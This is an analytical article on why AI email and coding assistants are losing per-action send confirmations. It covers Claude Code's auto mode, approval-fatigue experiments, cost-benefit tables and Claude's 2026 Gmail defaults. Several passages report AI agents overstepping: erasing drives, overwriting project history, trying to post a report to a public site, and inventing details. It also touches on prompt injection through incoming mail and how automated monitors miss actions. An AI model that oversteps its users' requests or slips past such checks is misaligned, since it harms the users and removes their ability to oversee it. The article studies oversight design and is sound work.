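# Why AI Assistants Stop Asking Before They Send: User Demand and the Loss of Send Confirmation

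## What a send confirmation does and why people turn it off

A send confirmation is the step in which an AI assistant shows its user a finished message and waits for approval before sending it. Email assistants ordinarily used to read the thread and write a reply, and a person pressed Send. During 2026 several assistants, including Anthropic's Claude, gained the ability to send email themselves, and some now do so without asking about each message.

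Writers on the subject call such assistants agents, but the field has not settled on a definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a stricter five-level scale on which only the top level, full autonomy, counts as an agent, and adds that most AI agents do not reach it. Anthropic's looser definition fits email better, since an assistant that can send mail is taking actions however often it stops to ask. It acts through a connector, the link that lets it read from or act in another service such as Gmail. How often it asks depends first on the default, the behaviour a user gets without changing any setting.

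### From request to delivery

Suppose a supplier asks whether Thursday's delivery can move to Monday, and the user tells the assistant to reply that Monday is fine. The assistant calls the email connector to fetch the thread, writes a reply, and calls the connector again to send it. Fetching and sending are separate functions, and vendors let users set different rules for them. The French company Mistral sorts the functions of each connector in its assistant, Work, into read-only ones (get, list, search) and interactive ones (create, update, send, delete). Mistral's *Safety and approvals* advises users to keep approving the interactive ones by hand until they trust the connector. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes the same split as the default in Claude's Gmail connector, which can read email without approval but needs approval to send it.

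The most cautious design is draft-only, meaning the assistant can write a message but cannot send it. Sortd, a tool for managing an inbox as a set of task lists, describes a setup like this in *Put your assistant on a schedule*. The assistant drafts replies at eight each weekday and leaves them for review, and nothing goes out unless the user has granted a separate permission to send. Administrators of Claude's business plans can get the same result by marking the send function "Blocked" and leaving search and summary on, as Anthropic suggests. Because permissions set this limit, not the model's instructions, neither a misread request nor a malicious line in an incoming email can cause it to send a message.

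Once an assistant has a function for sending messages, it can ask for confirmation before using it. For example, it shows the user its reply to a supplier and waits for an answer before sending. Mistral's dialog has three buttons: "Continue" approves this one action, "Decline" cancels it, and "Always allow" approves the function for the rest of the session.

"Always allow" lets a user approve a whole class of actions once, and it is offered alongside approval of a single message. Mistral also has a longer-lasting version, a toggle for each function in the connector's settings. In Claude, according to Anthropic, "Always allow" skips the prompt for that tool from then on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adds an option between single approval and "Always allow" that covers future low-risk actions on the same account, and it does not offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to members of managed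 workspaces. Where the permission applies to a function, it covers messages regardless of recipient or subject, so a user who chooses it for a note about Monday's delivery has also approved next month's reply to an angry client.

With an automated check, a separate model or rule reviews each action in the user's place and allows or blocks it. Claude's version is called Auto mode, and Anthropic warns that its check can miss risky actions. A check can also decide when to ask the user instead of blocking an action. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) used this design in an experiment with three versions of a message-writing agent. In one, participants approved or edited every message. In another, the agent ran the whole conversation and participants could only watch. In the intermediate version, the agent sent messages on its own unless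 it detected potentially sensitive information, in which case it held the message and asked the participant.

Without a check, the assistant sends the reply as soon as the model finishes writing it, and the user finds out from the Sent folder.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build the software around a model, lists approval beforehand, review afterwards and escalation on a risk signal as the common patterns of human oversight. Review afterwards works well when someone can still discard the result, as with a draft or a proposed change to a program. With email, the supplier already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it. The same review treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Whether a given assistant asks before sending usually depends on the plan, the mode and an option the user may have chosen weeks earlier.

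### What the approval protects

Mistral tells users to verify recipients, subject, content and destination before they click Continue. In the supplier's case, that brief check could catch several problems. Monday may not work because the warehouse closes for a holiday. The tone may be too curt for someone who has just done the user a favour. The assistant may have replied to everyone on the thread, including a competitor whom the supplier copied in by mistake. Or the text may be right but premature, because the user meant to ring the warehouse first.

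Sending without confirmation also puts the user's reputation at risk. Anthropic notes that anything a scheduled Claude task does through a connector appears to come from the user. A recipient who sees a familiar address has little reason to suspect that its owner never read the message. When Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail, TechRadar described serious embarrassment as the likely downside.

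A second model could do some of this checking, such as noticing a strange recipient or a password in the text. The warehouse's holiday is harder to catch, since the user may know of it only from a conversation in the corridor. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that some of the information that decides whether an action is right never enters the prompt, and that no model, however capable, can supply it. A guard model is also open to the same manipulation as the model it guards. They conclude that people must stay in the loop.

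Their argument shows that the user has the information, but not that the user will apply it when the dialog appears. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines."

### Undo and recall

A deleted file can often be restored from a backup, but a sent message can't be taken back once someone has read it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated industries, distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action itself. A confirmed email is therefore as irrevocable as an unconfirmed one, but the confirmation gives the user a last chance to correct the text before it goes out. Digital Trends made this point about Claude's Gmail feature, noting that a badly worded draft is easy to fix in the compose window and a sent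 message is not.

Mail services offer two limited remedies. The first is an undo delay, which holds a message briefly before sending it. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists delays of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* states that a Gmail message cannot be recalled after that. The second is recall, which removes a delivered message from the recipient's mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message*, this works only on unopened copies of messages sent between work or school accounts in the same organisation. The supplier works at another company, so recall would not reach the supplier's mailbox.

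The undo delay also helps only if the user is at the screen, as they usually are when they have just clicked Send themselves. They probably aren't when their assistant sends something at three in the morning. A stop button on the assistant does not help much either. Mistral, for example, tells users that interrupting a running action may fail, and that they should consider the action done if it has already reached the outside service.

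Anthropic sampled about a million actions that agents took through its API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to assistants that mainly handle email. The most popular compromise, asking only before risky steps, could remove most of the prompts in a coding tool. In an email assistant, it would mainly exempt searches and summaries, which vendors already let run without asking, and most of the remaining steps are sends.

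### The case for dropping it

Users who object to confirmations complain first about being interrupted. In *Constantly asking for permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that an agent kept asking for confirmation of things already confirmed, until it could not get anything done. Futurism raised a broader version of this objection to Operator, an early OpenAI agent that had to check with the user before sending an email or submitting an order. An agent is supposed to act on the user's behalf, and a user who has to supervise it gets less than the marketing promised.

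Confirming each message also takes time. Someone who approves forty messages a day at twenty seconds each spends about thirteen minutes on it, though most of that time goes to reading what will go out under their name.

Users' strongest reason for turning off confirmation is that they may not be there to respond, which no redesign of the dialog can fix. In *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld describes waking up to find that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had been waiting for permission to use its tools, and asks what a scheduled task is for if it cannot run unattended. Vendors have had to address the same problem for email. In Claude, a scheduled task that reaches a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user or finish without the tool, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* tells users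 to pre-authorise sending with "Always allow" if a task must finish without them, though the company recommends unattended runs for reading and summarising, and advises users to review any prompt that sends before they pre-authorise it. As Mistral describes it, the setting applies to the function rather than the task, so a user who switches it on to send one Monday report has apparently switched it on for every other message too.

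These complaints are weak evidence of what most people want, because they come from individuals annoyed enough to post, and the Antigravity complaint is about a programming tool. TechRadar found users of Google Workspace, the business suite that includes Gmail, divided over letting Claude send without permission.

Vendors have two reasons of their own, one practical and one commercial. In its announcement of new connector controls, Mistral advertises connectors that allow uninterrupted long-running tasks, and Anthropic observes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An agent that can work for hours is also a more valuable product than one that stops every minute.

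The other reason is that after approving enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic used the same argument when it replaced approval prompts in its coding tool with an automated check, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of those prompts. If the finding carries over to email, a send confirmation gives users little more than a feeling of control.

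Wang and colleagues agree that people tire of confirmations, but they think assistants should improve them rather than remove them. They compare confirmations to browser security warnings, which almost everyone once ignored and some people wanted to abolish. Researchers instead made the warnings simpler and less frequent and made the safe choice automatic, and users began to heed them. Wang and colleagues were also reassured by existing products. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while running, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change of default in August weakens the finding about relying on a model alone.

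Anthropic's study of autonomy found that experienced users of its coding tool approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the tool more often, so they still seem to be supervising it, in a different way. The company concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. That is persuasive for a program still being written, where a mistake can be fixed an hour later. But Gmail lets a user undo a send for 30 seconds at most. Outlook can recall mail sent within one organisation, but only until the recipient opens it, and a user who has gone to bed can't use either feature.

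Where send confirmation is disappearing, there are at least three possible explanations. If people don't want it, users should be turning it off themselves while it is still on by default. If it doesn't work, people should approve bad messages nearly as readily as good ones, and an automated check should catch more bad ones than people do, for messages as well as programming commands. If vendors are dropping it because their rivals do, they should loosen their defaults soon after a competitor does, whether or not anyone has shown that the change is safe.

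The explanations can all be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart. Once a vendor has turned confirmation off by default, a user who sends without it may have chosen to or may never have opened the settings. The best evidence about what people want therefore comes from products that still have confirmation on by default.

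## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how often people approve without reading

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that deletes a folder). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this default was deliberately conservative, and it kept people from leaving a large task to run unattended. Anthropic then made auto mode, its automated check, the default for individual and team plans. A later release extended the change to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

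The old prompts worked much like a send confirmation. Anthropic has counted how users answered them and tested what people do when the action shown is dangerous.

### What the approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post by its engineers, and has not explained the difference. But users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude presents before it starts. Anthropic infers that people read plans and approve prompts by reflex.

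That may be right, but the two rates would differ even if everyone read everything. A plan involves many choices that sensible people might disagree about, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different one. A request to run the project's tests gives users little reason to object. If one request in 200 were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.5% of requests. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users with a well-behaved assistant or from users who had stopped reading the requests.

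The settings people choose are better evidence that they dislike the prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent because such a program can do almost anything. The share with at least one rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

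Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. One click in months of use is enough to put someone in that group, so the figure overstates how many people work without supervision. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. That is a lot for a mode that Anthropic advises against outside isolated environments, though most sessions began with at least some prompts on.

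### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

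*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to measure directly whether an overseer's judgement has slipped. Every approval of a planted command is a mistake, so this method avoids the ambiguity of the 97% figure.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), just over half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

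The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product that these results favour, and it published them in the post announcing the new default. In the same post, it advertises that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program). This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat, and the design also leaves several questions open.

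The paid testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less reason to fear a command that deletes a project than a developer would after a month of work on it. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, so the bias could run either way. Anthropic also does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Testers who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest, so the late group may contain more careless people, and some of the fall from 17% to 5% may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

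Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, so the testers' 13.6% suggests that a few of them did notice something, but the two groups are different people. The engineers' earlier post gives a comparable figure for the automated check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions that Anthropic's own staff had run, so it was not scoring well by blocking everything.

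The check did less well on harder cases, missing 17% when the engineers tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses they examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Someone who asks Claude to clean up a pull request, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for a person who approves every action carefully. In August the company still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

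Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but less firmly than the size of the difference would suggest, because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The sample came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

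### Fatigue outside Anthropic's data

If the check beats an average reviewer but loses to a careful one, it matters how many reviewers are careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request.

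The sample came from professional contacts, online forums and social media, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. The 47.7% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. If half of users read closely, and close reading catches an obviously dangerous command, people should have stopped far more than 13.6%. Either practitioners overrate their own attention or the paid testers were unusually careless, or, probably, both to some degree. Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

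Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline rather than a preference, so a vendor should not treat a run of clicks on "allow" as a sign that the user wants the system to make the same decision from then on. This weakens any reading of the 97% as evidence that users don't want prompts. It doesn't weaken Anthropic's safety argument, which would be stronger if users clicked without thinking. As a remedy, Salerno and colleagues want prompts that make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it, while Anthropic wants fewer prompts. Of the practitioners surveyed, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

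Reviewers of finished work seem to relax too, although more slowly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer line comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

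Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly and say that better code could justify the extra approvals. Even after months of practice, these reviewers approved well under half of what they saw, and most of their other reviews were comments. Part of the gap between this rate and the 97% is probably because they were reviewing a complete piece of work with a purpose they could judge, which is closer to an email draft than to a shell command.

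*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires under load, but it uses only 125 coding actions, with language models in place of human judges. The paper describes its fatigue effect as simulated and proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step, so it offers a way to think about fatigue but does not measure it.

Skipping approval has done real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They cover 13 tools, and 97 concern Claude Code. Some describe agents that erased home directories or whole drives. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% involved a permanent loss.

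Human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the tool to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (a few reports fall into both groups). In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked for approval to run a long chain of shell commands and offered not to ask again for that type of command. Reading a prompt like that carefully may not help much.

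The reports in the collection mostly describe cases where nobody was asked, rather than cases where someone approved without reading. We can't tell from them how often either leads to harm, because people post when something has gone badly wrong and nobody counted the automatic approvals that went fine. In 83 of the reports, there was a weakness that could cause damage but no demonstrated damage. Zhong and colleagues traced more reports to the model's mistakes (168) and to gaps in the tools' safeguards (218) than to human review.

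### When a confirmation pays for itself

Even an inattentive reviewer is worth having if mistakes do enough harm. Let p be the share of drafts that would do harm if sent, H the average harm from sending one of them, and c the share of harmful drafts the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected harm per message is p × H. Review lowers this to p × (1 − c) × H, but someone has to spend time reading each message. Review is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, p × c × H, is greater than the value of the reading time.

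If a draft takes 15 seconds to review and the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, review costs $0.25 a message. Suppose, as an illustrative guess, that one draft in 200 is harmful, so p is 0.5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful drafts then saves money if H, the loss from sending one, is above about $63. That threshold rises to about $368 at the testers' 13.6%, and to $1,000 at the 5% that Anthropic found late in long sessions.

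A person who sends 40 messages a day would face a harmful draft about once a week. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful drafts would stop one roughly every six working days, while one who catches 13.6% would stop one every 37.

The $368 figure is probably too high for an inattentive reviewer, because someone who catches so little is unlikely to spend 15 seconds on each message. If they click after two seconds, review costs about three cents a message and is worthwhile once H is above $49. Careless confirmation gives little protection, but it also costs little, so these numbers give no strong reason to remove it. The case for removal has to rest on drawbacks the formula omits, such as the interruption itself or a job that waits all night for an answer.

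Two experiments replace some of these guesses with measurements. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

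With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second design restated the user's original restriction and explained in one sentence what the action would amount to, given the earlier steps. With this design, volunteers took a median of 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Hossain and colleagues tested a plain chronological log of the same facts and could not rule out that it worked as well as the second design.

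In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, about 8 seconds each.

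The table applies the formula to each case, with p at 0.5% and time at $60 an hour throughout.

| Reviewer | Seconds per decision | Catch rate | Cost of review | Review pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader (assumed) | 15 (assumed) | 80% | $0.25 | $63 |
| Anthropic's testers | 15 (assumed) | 13.6% | $0.25 | $368 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 15 (assumed) | 5% | $0.25 | $1,000 |
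| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 16.3 | 45% | $0.27 | $121 |
| Hossain and colleagues, restriction and consequence shown | 33.2 | 75.8% | $0.55 | $146 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7.9 | 59.6% | $0.13 | $44 |

The fuller prompt takes twice as long to read as the conventional one, so it needs a slightly higher H to break even. It costs about 28 cents more per message but stops another 31% of the harmful drafts, which makes it the better choice once H is above about $183. A user whose mistakes typically cost $1,000 would be better off with the fuller prompt.

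The catch rates from the experiments are probably too high for everyday use. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people keep looking for problems when they find them often. If one draft in 200 were harmful, a reviewer could go days without seeing a harmful one. The volunteers also refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 14.2% with the fuller one. The formula leaves out the time a real user would lose to each of these refusals.

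Treating H as a single average also hides how much the harm varies. Most bad emails lead only to an apology, but a few lose a client. A reviewer's value depends on how much of the total harm they prevent, not how many bad drafts they stop. Someone who fixes every typo but misses a wrong price has a high catch rate and prevents very little harm.

The formula also gives the value of adding a human reviewer to an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 6 of the 1,053 commands that the check would have let through. At that rate, with the same 15 seconds and the same p, having a person review everything as well is worth the cost only if H is above roughly $8,800. For most email, the check alone would therefore be the better choice, provided that it is as good at finding bad messages as it is at finding dangerous commands.

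### From commands to messages

The check probably isn't enough for email, because a bad message usually goes wrong in a different way. When Anthropic's engineers described the check, it had more than twenty default rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and bypassing review on shared systems. Some of these apply to email. A rule against sending internal data to outsiders might stop a price list from going to the wrong company. But none of the groups covers a rude sentence, a wrong date or a promise the user can't keep.

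The check also lacks the information needed to find many of these faults. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude tries to take, but the engineers removed tool results so that hostile text in a web page or file can't influence it. They accept that, as a result, the check can't determine whether Claude looked up or invented a job number the user never mentioned.

The same problem would come up constantly in email. Suppose a supplier writes that 14 pallets will arrive on Monday, and the assistant drafts a reply confirming 40. A check built this way would receive the reply but not the supplier's email, so it couldn't compare the two numbers, and confirming a delivery would look like what the user asked for. The user has probably read the supplier's email and has a fair chance of noticing the error. Anthropic may have designed the check differently for other products. In October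 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but it says the figures it published in August are for Claude Code only.

Yan's experiment included a check closer to this kind of work, in which a model reviewed each action against the user's task and either allowed it or referred it to the participant. It allowed the dinner RSVP, a message to a roommate and a meeting invitation, all of which the user had asked for. It referred all seven cases of overreach, including an unrequested phone call to the airport and a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The model did well at judging whether a message should go out at all, but the participants then approved 46% of the overreach it referred to them. A check that refers doubtful actions to the user still depends on the user's attention at that moment, whereas Claude Code's check normally blocks the action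 and lets Claude look for another way.

Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues put a wrong date or a curt phrase into a message that the user otherwise wanted to send, and Anthropic's experiment involved only commands. So there is no measure of how often people, or a check, catch what is likely the most common kind of bad draft.

People may well do better with messages than with commands, because they have been reading and writing email for years and they know the recipient. Yan's participants did not approve everything by reflex. Of the 34 who approved actions one by one, 30 let the assistant call the airport, and only 7 let it post publicly about the trip. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Few people approve 50 emails in one sitting, so they should be nearer the start of the testers' decline than the end. But even at the start, the testers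 caught only about 17%.

The two groups also differ in what they say they want. Yan let 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, and 31 of them chose to be asked before the assistant sent or published anything. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Both groups answered before they had used such prompts for email, and Claude Code users have changed their settings quickly after using prompts. When Yan's participants reached the prompts their own rules produced, they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

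So the $8,800 threshold doesn't apply to an error like the 40 pallets. If the check never notices that kind of mistake, the relevant catch rate is the user's own, 13.6%, and a confirmation would still be worth 15 seconds whenever the mistake was likely to cost more than about $368.

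## Claude and Gmail: how the default moved in 2026

Claude became able to send email from Gmail on 18 August 2026, and by default it asked the user to approve each message first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, the automated check it had built for programming, would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. If the change went ahead on schedule, Claude asked for approval by default in Gmail for about ten weeks.

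### Before August: reading, then drafting

In December 2025, Claude could search a Gmail account and answer questions about what it found, but according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, it could not create or modify an email. By the end of July 2026, it could also put a draft reply in the user's mailbox. O'Callaghan, writing for Fyxer, a competing email assistant, said that Claude "drafts but doesn't send". Fyxer has an interest in pointing out what Claude can't do, but journalists described the same gap when Anthropic added sending. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, called the missing ability to send a notable omission.

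Claude could already send email for some companies. On 7 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its Microsoft 365 connector gained tools for drafting, sending and organising email. Employees could use them only after an administrator of Microsoft Entra, which controls access to a company's Microsoft accounts, approved the new permissions and an admin switched the tools on. Individual Gmail subscribers have no administrator, so when Claude became able to send through Gmail, the only safeguards were the user and the default setting.

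On 1 December, Anthropic's documentation still described the Gmail connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify messages. That description is almost certainly out of date. It rules out drafting, which Claude had been able to do since July at the latest, and its list of limits closely resembles the one in the help article of December 2025. The documentation also names the Ultra plan, which first appears in the release notes in November, so someone seems to have updated the list of plans and left the rest alone. On 3 December, the connector's entry in Anthropic's public directory, *Gmail*, listed tools called "send_message", "reply" and "forward".

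### 18 August: sending, with approval on

Anthropic announced on X that Claude would now draft and send a reply on request, telling users, "You control when it needs your approval." The feature was for paid plans only. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude could send, reply and forward, and by default it asked for approval before each. Users could turn the confirmation off, but on Team and Enterprise plans the organisation's owners decided whether members could do so.

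Four days earlier, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions, so for a while it required routine approvals for email but not for programming.

The separation was less strict in the browser. Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read and click on web pages, so it could in principle send a message by clicking a site's Send button. On Max and Team plans, the extension's side panel ran as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, as of 30 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Auto was already the default there. Anthropic says Claude needs approval for every action on some websites but does not name them, so it is unclear whether Gmail's site was one of them.

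### The reaction in August

Most of the objections were about mistakes that a person reading the draft might have caught. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* quoted two X users. One joked that the hard part was never sending the email but "the apology email it sends next". The other feared that Claude would make something up and expose the user's costs or another client's intellectual property, and wrote that "Claude can apologize but not get your client back." TechRadar mentioned that some users supported the launch but quoted only critics, so the article gives little idea of how common either view was.

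Most of the arguments for the feature came from journalists. Schoon called it a big step forward. Digital Trends' *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf* argued that it could save people with repetitive email considerable time on routine replies, follow-ups and forwarding, but noted that removing the confirmation step puts more responsibility on the user. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* was warier and recommended keeping approval on for every send. Its reviewer uses AI for practically everything but was still not comfortable pasting an email into a chatbot to get a draft.

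Some of the alarm may have come from confusion about what Anthropic had released. Schoon's headline emphasised sending without approval, although the article said approval was the default. Hindustan Times' *Claude can now read and reply to your Gmail messages* wrongly presented the approval step as fixed, without mentioning that users could turn it off. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* said Claude sends straight away unless the user has the right setting on, then advised readers to leave the default "ask before sending" behaviour active. That advice matched Anthropic's help page at the time, while the description fits an account where someone has already turned approval off.

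A person complaining on X may have objected to an optional setting or may have believed that Claude never asked. Either way, the complaints show that some people cared about the confirmation, but they are weak evidence of how many would have kept it.

The settings people chose between August and late October would be better evidence, because confirmation was on by default then and anyone who disliked it could turn it off. Anthropic published similar figures for Claude Code but does not appear to have published any for Gmail. Without them, it's hard to tell whether users were tired of confirming emails before Anthropic changed the default.

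### 22 October: auto mode beyond programming

Anthropic had been merging its products for several weeks by then. On 16 September it began rolling out a version of Claude in which any conversation could do what Cowork does, starting with Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* includes the line "You keep the final say" in its summary. After the merger, someone who thought of Claude as a chatbot was also using an agent that could take on long tasks and would stop often if it needed approval for each step.

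Anthropic announced the new default in an update at the top of its August post about Claude Code. From the following week, new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. In the post, Anthropic gives fewer interruptions and better safety as its reasons for auto mode. It is harder to establish whether competition also played a part.

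People who used Claude only for email could easily have missed this. The update appeared at the top of an article about a programming tool, and as of 15 November the release notes had no entry for the new default or for Gmail sending. Anthropic may have told users in other ways, such as a notice inside its other apps like the one it had promised Claude Code users.

On 29 October, in the week when the change was due, Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* still described approval as the default for every send and did not mention auto mode. By 27 November, Anthropic had added the words "outside Auto mode" in five places and explained that, in auto mode, Claude can send, reply and forward without asking unless the automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Either the rollout was slow or, for up to a month, the page described a confirmation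 step that new sessions no longer had.

The November version also lets Claude open attachments of up to about 12 MB, whereas in October it could see only their metadata. More of what strangers send to a user can therefore reach Claude, at the same time as fewer of its replies need the user's approval.

### A new user who changes nothing

Someone might subscribe to Claude Pro in December, connect Gmail and ask Claude to tell a supplier that Monday is fine. According to the October announcement, the session would start in auto mode. According to the November help page, Claude can send email in auto mode without asking. A Pro subscriber has no organisation that could require approval, so the reply would probably go out before the user saw it, as long as the check found nothing wrong.

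This is an inference from two documents, and Anthropic does not describe this exact case in either. The help page adds some support, because Anthropic advises people who want to approve sends themselves to switch to Manual mode or change the tool's setting. They would not need that advice if auto mode still asked by default. But "can run" is weaker than "will run", and Anthropic has not listed which apps count as "most".

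The table applies the same reasoning to each plan, assuming that nobody has changed a setting.

| Plan | Announced default for new sessions | What probably happens when the user asks Claude to send an email |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Not mentioned | Claude asks, if it can send at all (at launch, sending was for paid plans only) |
| Pro and Max | Auto, in most apps | The email goes out unless the check flags it |
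| Ultra | Not mentioned, though Claude Code already defaults to auto on this plan | Unclear |
| Team | Auto, in most apps | The email goes out unless the check flags it or the organisation requires approval |
| Enterprise | Auto, but only after an email to administrators | Claude asks until the default changes |

This would be easy to test with a new account, a second mailbox and a handful of requests, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Anthropic says it used what it learned from testing auto mode in Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it gives no results for email.

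According to Engadget, Claude warns users about hidden instructions in incoming mail when they first allow it to send. If a session starts in auto mode, the user may never reach the prompt where that warning appears. A test could settle whether this happens.

### What the check might stop

Anthropic describes the check in Claude Code as blocking actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An email to a supplier is both irreversible and aimed outside that environment, so a check that applied this description literally would stop nearly every email. But the help page implies that ordinary emails get through, most likely because the user asked for them, since Anthropic says that auto mode also checks whether actions match what the user intended. If so, the check allows the reply about Monday, which the user requested, but should stop Claude from forwarding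 a folder of invoices that nobody had mentioned.

One incident that Anthropic reports from its staff's use of Claude Code resembles a misdirected email. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt, and the user got to decide what to do next. A check should be best at catching mistakes like this, where the content is fine but the audience is wrong, because the destination is visible in the action itself. It is much less likely to catch an error in the text, like the 40 pallets.

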